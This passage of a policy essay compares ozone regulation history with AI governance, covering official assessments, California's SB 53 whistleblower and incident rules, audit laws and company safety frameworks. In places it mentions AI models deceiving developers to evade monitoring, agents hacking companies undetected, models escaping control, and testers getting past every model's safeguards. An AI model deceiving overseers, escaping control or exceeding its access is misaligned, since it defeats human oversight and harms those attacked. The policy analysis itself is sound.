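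DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for better science. DuPont did not specify what evidence would be enough, so it could decide that for itself.

### The Academy's report of 1976

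In June 1975 a federal task force left the decision on regulation to a forthcoming study by the National Academy of Sciences. The next month the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected a request by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for a ban. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gives insufficient evidence as the reason. The Academy published its report in September 1976. That November the CPSC granted a petition from the same group and said that CFC sprays appeared to present an unreasonable risk. The CPSC and two other agencies later said they had committed themselves to a phase-out in response to the report.

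The Academy's committee had not found proof, but it estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, though the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20%. In theory, past emissions had already destroyed about 0.5%, a loss nobody could detect because ozone levels naturally vary by about 5% in either direction. The committee thought regulation would almost certainly be necessary at some point, but that waiting two years would do little harm. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, it estimated that such a delay would destroy no more than one-sixth of 1% of the ozone and, more than a century later, cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year.

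Officials drew opposite conclusions from this. In December 1976 Russell Train, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called for action "without further delay", arguing that the agencies had to start at once to finish their rules within the Academy's two years (Train, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, 1976). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) repeated the Academy's 7% estimate but stressed the uncertainty. The Commission proposed more research and a freeze on production capacity, but no ban, and noted that about 50,000 British jobs depended on CFCs. The Academy's report made either policy easier to defend, but the expected costs probably influenced the choice more than the report did.

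Some American companies had acted before the report came out. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and competitors followed. These firms successfully advertised against CFC products, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Emissions from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). The federal ban, which took effect in stages from October 1978, covered most of the remaining emissions. It was also fairly cheap, since sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, according to the CPSC.

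### Lower estimates and the ozone hole

Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and the Academy's later estimates did not consistently support doing so.

| Academy estimate | Predicted loss of ozone | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | US agencies banned most CFC aerosols |
| By 1980 | 16% | The EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses |
| 1982 and 1983 | 2 to 4% | Pressure for new rules eased |

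In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration also disliked new regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFC spray cans were gone. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which customers would not buy while CFCs were cheaper. But the falling estimates of ozone loss gave anyone who wanted to wait an official figure to cite, just as the 1976 report had helped those who wanted to act.

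In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. The official models had predicted nothing like it. Several research stations had recorded low ozone levels since 1981, but according to Andersen and colleagues, their scientists did not check with one another. A Japanese team published first but did not realise what it had found.

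Scientists argued for two more years about whether CFCs or natural changes in the weather had caused the hole. Before they finished, in September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production of the main CFCs by about half by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described the treaty to the Senate as preventive action that imposed real costs to avert dangers that rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts" (Benedick, 2005). Economists also helped. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers influenced the cabinet's position.

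So new evidence, rather than an assessment, broke the deadlock, but the treaty gave later assessments a regular role in decisions. It required members to base future controls on expert reviews of the science, technology and economics. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, lists scientific reviews in 1989, 1991 and 1994 that informed changes to the treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, so producers had less to gain from a government that refused to join.

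### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986, DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. Its scientists had just found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 international assessment. DuPont said publicly that it still saw no immediate danger. It had previously asked governments to wait because it expected answers fairly soon, but it now thought the answers might take decades and considered a limit prudent in the meantime.

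DuPont took the second step in less than three weeks. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over parts of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by up to 3% since 1969, and by more in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that company officials attributed the decision to the panel's findings. One of DuPont's own scientists had sat on the panel, which probably made its findings harder for managers to dismiss.

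Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered more than DuPont admitted. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and the main CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and thought only a few large companies could make them. Customers would pay that price only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. The company also feared that Congress or the EPA would impose stricter rules on American firms alone.

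In the earlier formula, the price of a precaution, c, is negative for a company that expects to profit from the precaution. If c is −1 and there is no penalty for a false alarm, the risk threshold falls below zero, so the company will support the precaution even if it thinks there is no danger.

Commercial interest does not fully explain how the producers behaved. Maxwell and Briscoe say that the European producers had the same long-term interests as DuPont, yet Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer, remained sceptical even after governments had signed the treaty. The Europeans still had a large aerosol market to protect, and DuPont had scientists and lobbyists who had followed the issue for years. Commercial interest explains why DuPont was willing to leave the business, but the 1988 assessment best explains why it announced this in March instead of a year or two later.

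### Climate assessments

UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate science in 1988, before the Montreal Protocol came into force. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and by 2021 its scientists were calling it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

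Maxwell and Briscoe foresaw much of this in 1997. Fewer than six major companies made most CFCs, and they could profit from replacing them. The cost to users was small and widely spread, since CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Cutting carbon emissions, by contrast, would impose concentrated losses on industries with strong reason to resist, for benefits spread across the world.

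The IPCC's reports have still helped people who wanted to act. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on the IPCC's reports, so the judges did not have to decide the science for themselves.

A few companies build the most capable AI models, just as a few companies made CFCs. But CFCs were a mature product with poor margins, while the most capable models are the main business of some of the companies that build them. None of these companies has a safer substitute ready that would earn more if governments restricted those models.

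### Official assessments of AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the known safeguards work. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

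The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may mean adopting measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. It also reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Employees at other companies who want similar safeguards can now cite the report to show that competitors have adopted them.

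But the report does not recommend specific policies. That makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the science, but it also leaves the employee without an official answer about what her company should do. The Academy's committee went further in 1976, when it said that some regulation would almost certainly be needed. Even without recommendations, the AI report lost a supporter when the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

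The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel is to write an annual summary, policy-relevant but not prescriptive, for governments to discuss at meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. These meetings give the panel a regular audience, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone scientists, but they cannot tighten binding limits because there is no comparable treaty on AI.

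Government testing institutes provide evidence about particular systems. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST in the United States, have tested some models before release by agreement with the developers. The British institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Such a result is more useful than a general review in an argument about one release, but the institute depends on the company for early access and cannot block the release.

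Legislators have begun to use expert reviews of AI. In 2025 a group of academics appointed by California's governor published a frontier AI policy report that drew on the International AI Safety Report. The state's law on frontier developers, passed that September, refers to the group's work in its opening findings. This is evidence that the group's work helped legislators justify the law, but it doesn't show that it changed their votes.

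### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey is weaker evidence, because it collects opinions without examining the reasons for them. Grace nevertheless gave a survey result as an example of something a worried person can point to. The median researcher had estimated about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Her group, AI Impacts, ran its largest survey in late 2023 and received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median answer to its main question about extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was again 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

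Only about 15% of the people invited took part. If 38% of them gave a figure of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if all those who did not reply would have given a lower figure, to about 91%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, and the researchers found no sign of a large bias, but the survey alone cannot show where in that range the true share lies.

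The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. The 5% figure supports the claim that concern is common among researchers, but using it in a calculation as if it were a measured failure rate would be a mistake.

### Scientists who worry more than the panel

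Official assessments can also isolate someone who raises the alarm early. In March 1988 an American television programme invited Rowland to discuss ozone alongside another scientist who favoured strict controls and a representative of DuPont. A DuPont manager complained about the balance and suggested replacing one of the two scientists with a "true, objective scientist", Robert Watson, who had just chaired the panel on ozone loss. The programme dropped Rowland, the Los Angeles Times reported. He had served on the same panel, and its findings supported what he had been saying for 14 years. The broadcast was planned for 24 March, the day DuPont announced it would give up CFCs.

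Panels that seek agreement tend to move slowly and leave out what their members cannot yet support. The ozone assessments of 1982 and 1983 were reassuring while instruments in Antarctica were already recording ozone loss. AI changes faster than the atmosphere, so an annual report may describe models that companies have already replaced. Bengio's group published two shorter updates in autumn 2025 for this reason.

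This does not mean that the most worried scientist is usually right. Before the evidence arrives, outsiders may be unable to tell a scientist who is right, as Rowland was, from one who is mistaken, and a panel's review is one of the better ways to find out. A panel can reduce the harm to dissenters by publishing the range of views it considers reasonable. In 1976, a chemist who predicted a 15% loss of ozone was at twice the Academy's best estimate, but could point out that 15% was well within its range of 2 to 20%.

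## Laws on whistleblowers, safety plans and audits at AI companies

An AI researcher worried about a model can now cite an official scientific report, but the report does not stop her employer from dismissing her or a rival from releasing a similar model while her company runs more tests. Since 2025, legislators have begun to deal with both problems. California has gone furthest, with laws that protect some employees who report dangers, require safety plans from the largest developers and set rules for auditors.

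### The dispute over leaving OpenAI

When researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

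That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. The employees asked companies to stop enforcing the confidentiality agreements against critics and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed.

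### What California's SB 53 protects

California addressed part of the letter with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers may not punish a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports.

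The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules on matters such as safety plans and incident reports.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

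Under SB 53, a company may not punish an employee who had good grounds for reporting a danger, even if the danger turns out not to exist. The law therefore reduces the harm that a false alarm can do to an employee's career, which professional codes of ethics have rarely done.

SB 53 protects a covered employee only when she reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, so it would not have protected the kind of public warning that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give.

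Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. A person needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

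If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to her report. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether leaving her unprotected would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

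### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains the model or runs its servers may not qualify, even if she is the first to notice something wrong. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026) reports that internet freedom advocates think legislators weakened the law so much that it no longer effectively protected whistleblowers. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

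The critics are right about the definition, but employees it leaves out still have some protection. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own published safety plan. It also leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager. An engineer outside the covered group is therefore protected if she reports that the company broke its plan. She has much less protection if she reports a danger that breaks no rule, which was the complaint in the 2024 letter.

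A hypothetical employee, Priya, tests models for a large developer in San Francisco. The company's published plan requires an outside laboratory to check any model that scores above a set level on questions about viruses. A new model exceeds that level ten days before its launch, and her manager tells her to skip the outside check. She objects to him in writing. SB 53 already protects that objection because her manager has authority over her.

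She then uses the anonymous channel. A month later she hears that the company is looking into her report, but by then the model is on sale. She writes to the attorney general, and two weeks later the company dismisses her, citing a reorganisation. The timing and her manager's messages might persuade a court that her reports contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence for its explanation, such as a staffing plan that listed her job for removal before she first objected.

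Her colleague Sam, who prepares training data, saw the same messages. He is probably not a covered employee, but he can rely on the general law because skipping the check violated the plan.

Suppose instead that the model scored just below the set level, and that Priya and Sam think the questions were too easy. The company has broken no rule. Priya still has protection if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, though the company's lawyers would say that doubts about a test are too vague. Grace Pierce lost her case in New Jersey for a similar reason, since she could show only that saccharin was controversial. Sam has hardly any protection. Neither of them can delay the launch in either version.

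Many serious complaints also do not concern catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 probably covers a warning about harm to children only if the warning also involves a weapon, an autonomous attack, a loss of control or a breach of the law's own rules.

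### Protection in New York, Europe and Congress

Other laws define the protected group more broadly.

| | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
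| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Pending in early November 2026 |

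New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on the state's labour law. That law protects employees who report dangers even when no rule has been broken, so someone with Sam's job may be better protected in New York than in California.

The EU directive protects a person who goes to the press in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of law, so it offers less protection to someone worried about a risk that no rule yet addresses.

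Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be an AI security weakness or violation. Violations would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill offers no financial reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November.

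### How complaints have fared under an older law

Employees can lose most cases even when the burden of proof is generous to them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, and its burden of proof shifts in the same way as SB 53's. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of decisions, employees won 3.6% of the cases decided by the Labor Department's investigators and 6.5% of those that went on to administrative judges. These figures exclude employees who received settlements.

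Moberly found that many employees lost on legal questions, such as whether the Act covered them, before anyone weighed the employer's reasons for dismissing them. If AI cases go the same way, SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee may matter more than its favourable burden of proof.

A retaliation lawsuit can also last longer than most people can keep fighting it. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, lost his job at the bank UBS in 2012 after he complained of pressure to slant his reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, and an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that an employee does not have to prove the employer intended to retaliate. A year later the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time over the wording of an instruction to the jury.

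### Putting rivals under the same duty

A company that wants to be careful may fear losing customers to a less careful one, and whistleblower protection doesn't help with that. SB 53 addresses the problem by giving all large frontier developers the same duties. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it responds. The framework must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and the company's internal use of its own models.

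The company must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Companies that already did this voluntarily no longer have to worry that a large rival will save time by publishing nothing. An employee who wants an assessment finished before a launch can cite the law, much as signatories of the EU's code of practice can cite their promises.

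But SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its safety plan says. Suppose one developer promises 60 days of outside testing before every major release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both stop after ten days, only the first has clearly broken the law. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans. They can also weaken a plan, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main pressure against vague or weak plans is public criticism, since the law lets outsiders compare the plans and forbids materially false statements about them.

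California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary. A company can therefore report an incident without giving its competitors information to use against it. Unlike the FAA's arrangement with pilots, SB 53 does not promise leniency to those who report.

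The definition of an incident is also narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is why the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported.

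Only the attorney general can sue over these duties, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of these takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The fine alone would not make a large developer delay a valuable launch, but a public lawsuit for breaking its own safety plan might, because customers and investors would hear about it.

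### How an audit counts in court

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, describes California as the first state to regulate who may carry out AI audits. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

Legislators reduced the legal protection that a company would gain from an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harm from any AI model that a state-approved private body had certified. A later draft gave the company only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

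Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit counts only as evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance of being sued for $100 million over an accident and would lose such a case 60% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $3 million. If a certificate gave the company immunity, it would pay up to $3 million for one and then have no financial reason to fear the lawsuit. If an audit only lowered its chance of losing to 50%, the expected loss would fall to $2.5 million. The audit would then be worth only $500,000 in court, but the company would keep most of its financial reason to prevent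 the accident.

The final version is safer for the public, though it may persuade fewer companies to pay for an audit. An audit can also hurt the company that commissioned it. If the company doesn't fix a fault the auditor listed, an injured customer's lawyer will want to show the report to the jury. A company that expects bad findings may therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it can assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the scheme as a flexible way to carry out a recommendation by the governor's expert panel.

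AB 1405 sets the minimum rules for everyone else. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit must register first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. They must also record what they could not examine. The law protects an auditor's employees who tell the attorney general that their firm is breaking the rules.

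Legislators removed a useful safeguard from AB 1405. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

### Newsom's order and Anthropic's draft bill

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the state to carry them out sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It makes the criteria for verification organisations due by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and the register of auditors due by December 2027 instead of January 2029.

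The order also gave a state agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider placing outside auditors inside the largest developers' laboratories to verify their safety plans. It also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside organisation would keep testing, and a wider definition of incidents that would cover the recent losses of control. The order imposes none of these measures on companies. On 23 September, the governor announced experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

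Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would cover, has written a federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

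Unlike SB 53, the bill would let the government suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

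This places the burden of proof on the government, whereas for new drugs Congress has placed it on the company. A department official who was only unsure about a model, as Frances Kelsey was about thalidomide in early 1961, could not hold it back. The draft would still help a developer that wanted to wait. An evaluator's warning to the department would give the developer's board a reason to delay independent of its own staff's judgement, and every rival above the threshold would face the same reviews.

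### Does the law reward paperwork?

SB 53 mostly requires documents, and the new audit laws also focus on procedures. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as one that checked whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text refers to an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer that followed its procedures could pass such an audit even if its model were dangerous.

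BSA, a software industry group, objected that approving auditors before the field has matured could favour particular tests too early. It also questioned whether SB 813 did enough to ensure that auditors were competent. The first objection has some force, because researchers still disagree about how to test frontier models. But it applies less to an audit of whether a company kept its promises. An auditor doesn't need to know which test is best to establish that a company skipped an outside check it had promised.

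Documents also help people who are already worried. The plan turned Priya's disagreement with her manager into a possible breach of the law. A vaguer plan would have helped her much less, and legislators could reduce that problem by setting some of the required tests themselves.

No official figures exist yet on how often employees use SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general is due to summarize their reports each year. A large number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that employees trusted the system or that companies had become more careless.

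### Conflicting state rules

A developer that sells throughout the United States may have to report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, under different definitions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some funding from states with such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration presented the order as a way to replace a patchwork of rules and keep pace with China. Governors and members of both parties objected, and Congress had passed no national framework to replace the state laws.

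Complying with the patchwork of state laws adds costs, but companies of this size can manage them. A developer can use the shortest deadline everywhere and write one safety plan that satisfies the strictest state. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. It also blocks new local ordinances on the same subject.

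Uncertainty about which rules will survive may do more harm than the differences between them, because a company that prepares early for one set may find that Congress has replaced it. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but there are competing proposals. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two more proposals, one to make it easier for injured people to sue developers and another to address catastrophic risks.

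### Large firms and newcomers

Some critics of AI regulation argue that it protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. The voluntary audits could have this effect, since large and small companies alike may want an audit as evidence if a customer sues. If a good audit costs $2 million, that is 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million.

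The complaint is weaker against SB 53 itself, because most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic information about its models, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. It does not need a safety framework and is not subject to the $1 million civil penalty.

The revenue test may even favour some newcomers too much. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but almost no sales could train a model as capable as anyone's without publishing a safety plan. Anthropic's proposal would close this gap by also covering companies that train very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That rule would suit Anthropic, since it would put well-funded challengers under the same duties, but it would also protect any careful developer from rivals that could otherwise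 avoid those duties because their revenue was low.

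## AI companies' own thresholds and the pauses of 2026

California makes the largest AI developers follow their own safety plans but lets them decide most of what the plans contain. Many of these plans began as voluntary safety frameworks. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most capable models more than once. Only one of these decisions clearly resulted from a written threshold.

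### Deciding before the test result

A safety framework specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it and a response. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these capability thresholds as conditional red lines. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a model has Critical hacking ability under the framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

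A threshold set in advance lets an employee halt work without showing that a disaster is likely, just as students must leave a dormitory when the alarm rings even if no one has seen a fire. A company would also be embarrassed to ignore its own threshold, so managers who doubt the danger still have a reason to comply.

In the earlier worked example, with a false-alarm penalty of 5 and no penalty for inaction, a precaution was worth taking only if the risk exceeded 40%. If a published rule cuts the false-alarm penalty to 1, because colleagues no longer see a pause as panic, the threshold drops to about 18%. If the company would also lose 1 unit of reputation for breaking the rule, whether or not harm followed, the threshold drops to about 9%. But if rivals keep working and lost sales raise the cost of the precaution from 1 to 5, the company gains from pausing only if the risk exceeds about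 45%, even with the rule in place.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, as part of safeguards the company activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

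Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. In its own explanation, Anthropic also said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

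The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself public goals and grades its progress, but it describes the goals as nonbinding. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

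The critics are right that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to become very expensive. It deserves some credit for refusing to keep the pledge in name by defining those levels loosely. Ambiguous tests are the weaker of its reasons for withdrawing the pledge, because a company can promise to act unless the tests rule the danger out. Anthropic says it already acted this way when results were unclear. Competition is a more serious obstacle, and a company cannot remove it by rewording its own policy.

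### Low scores for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the task.

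The frameworks' wording makes them hard to rely on in an argument. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow companies to lower their standards together.

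The scores reflect what companies have written, not what they do, and they involve some subjective judgement. They also date from before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

### Six decisions to hold back

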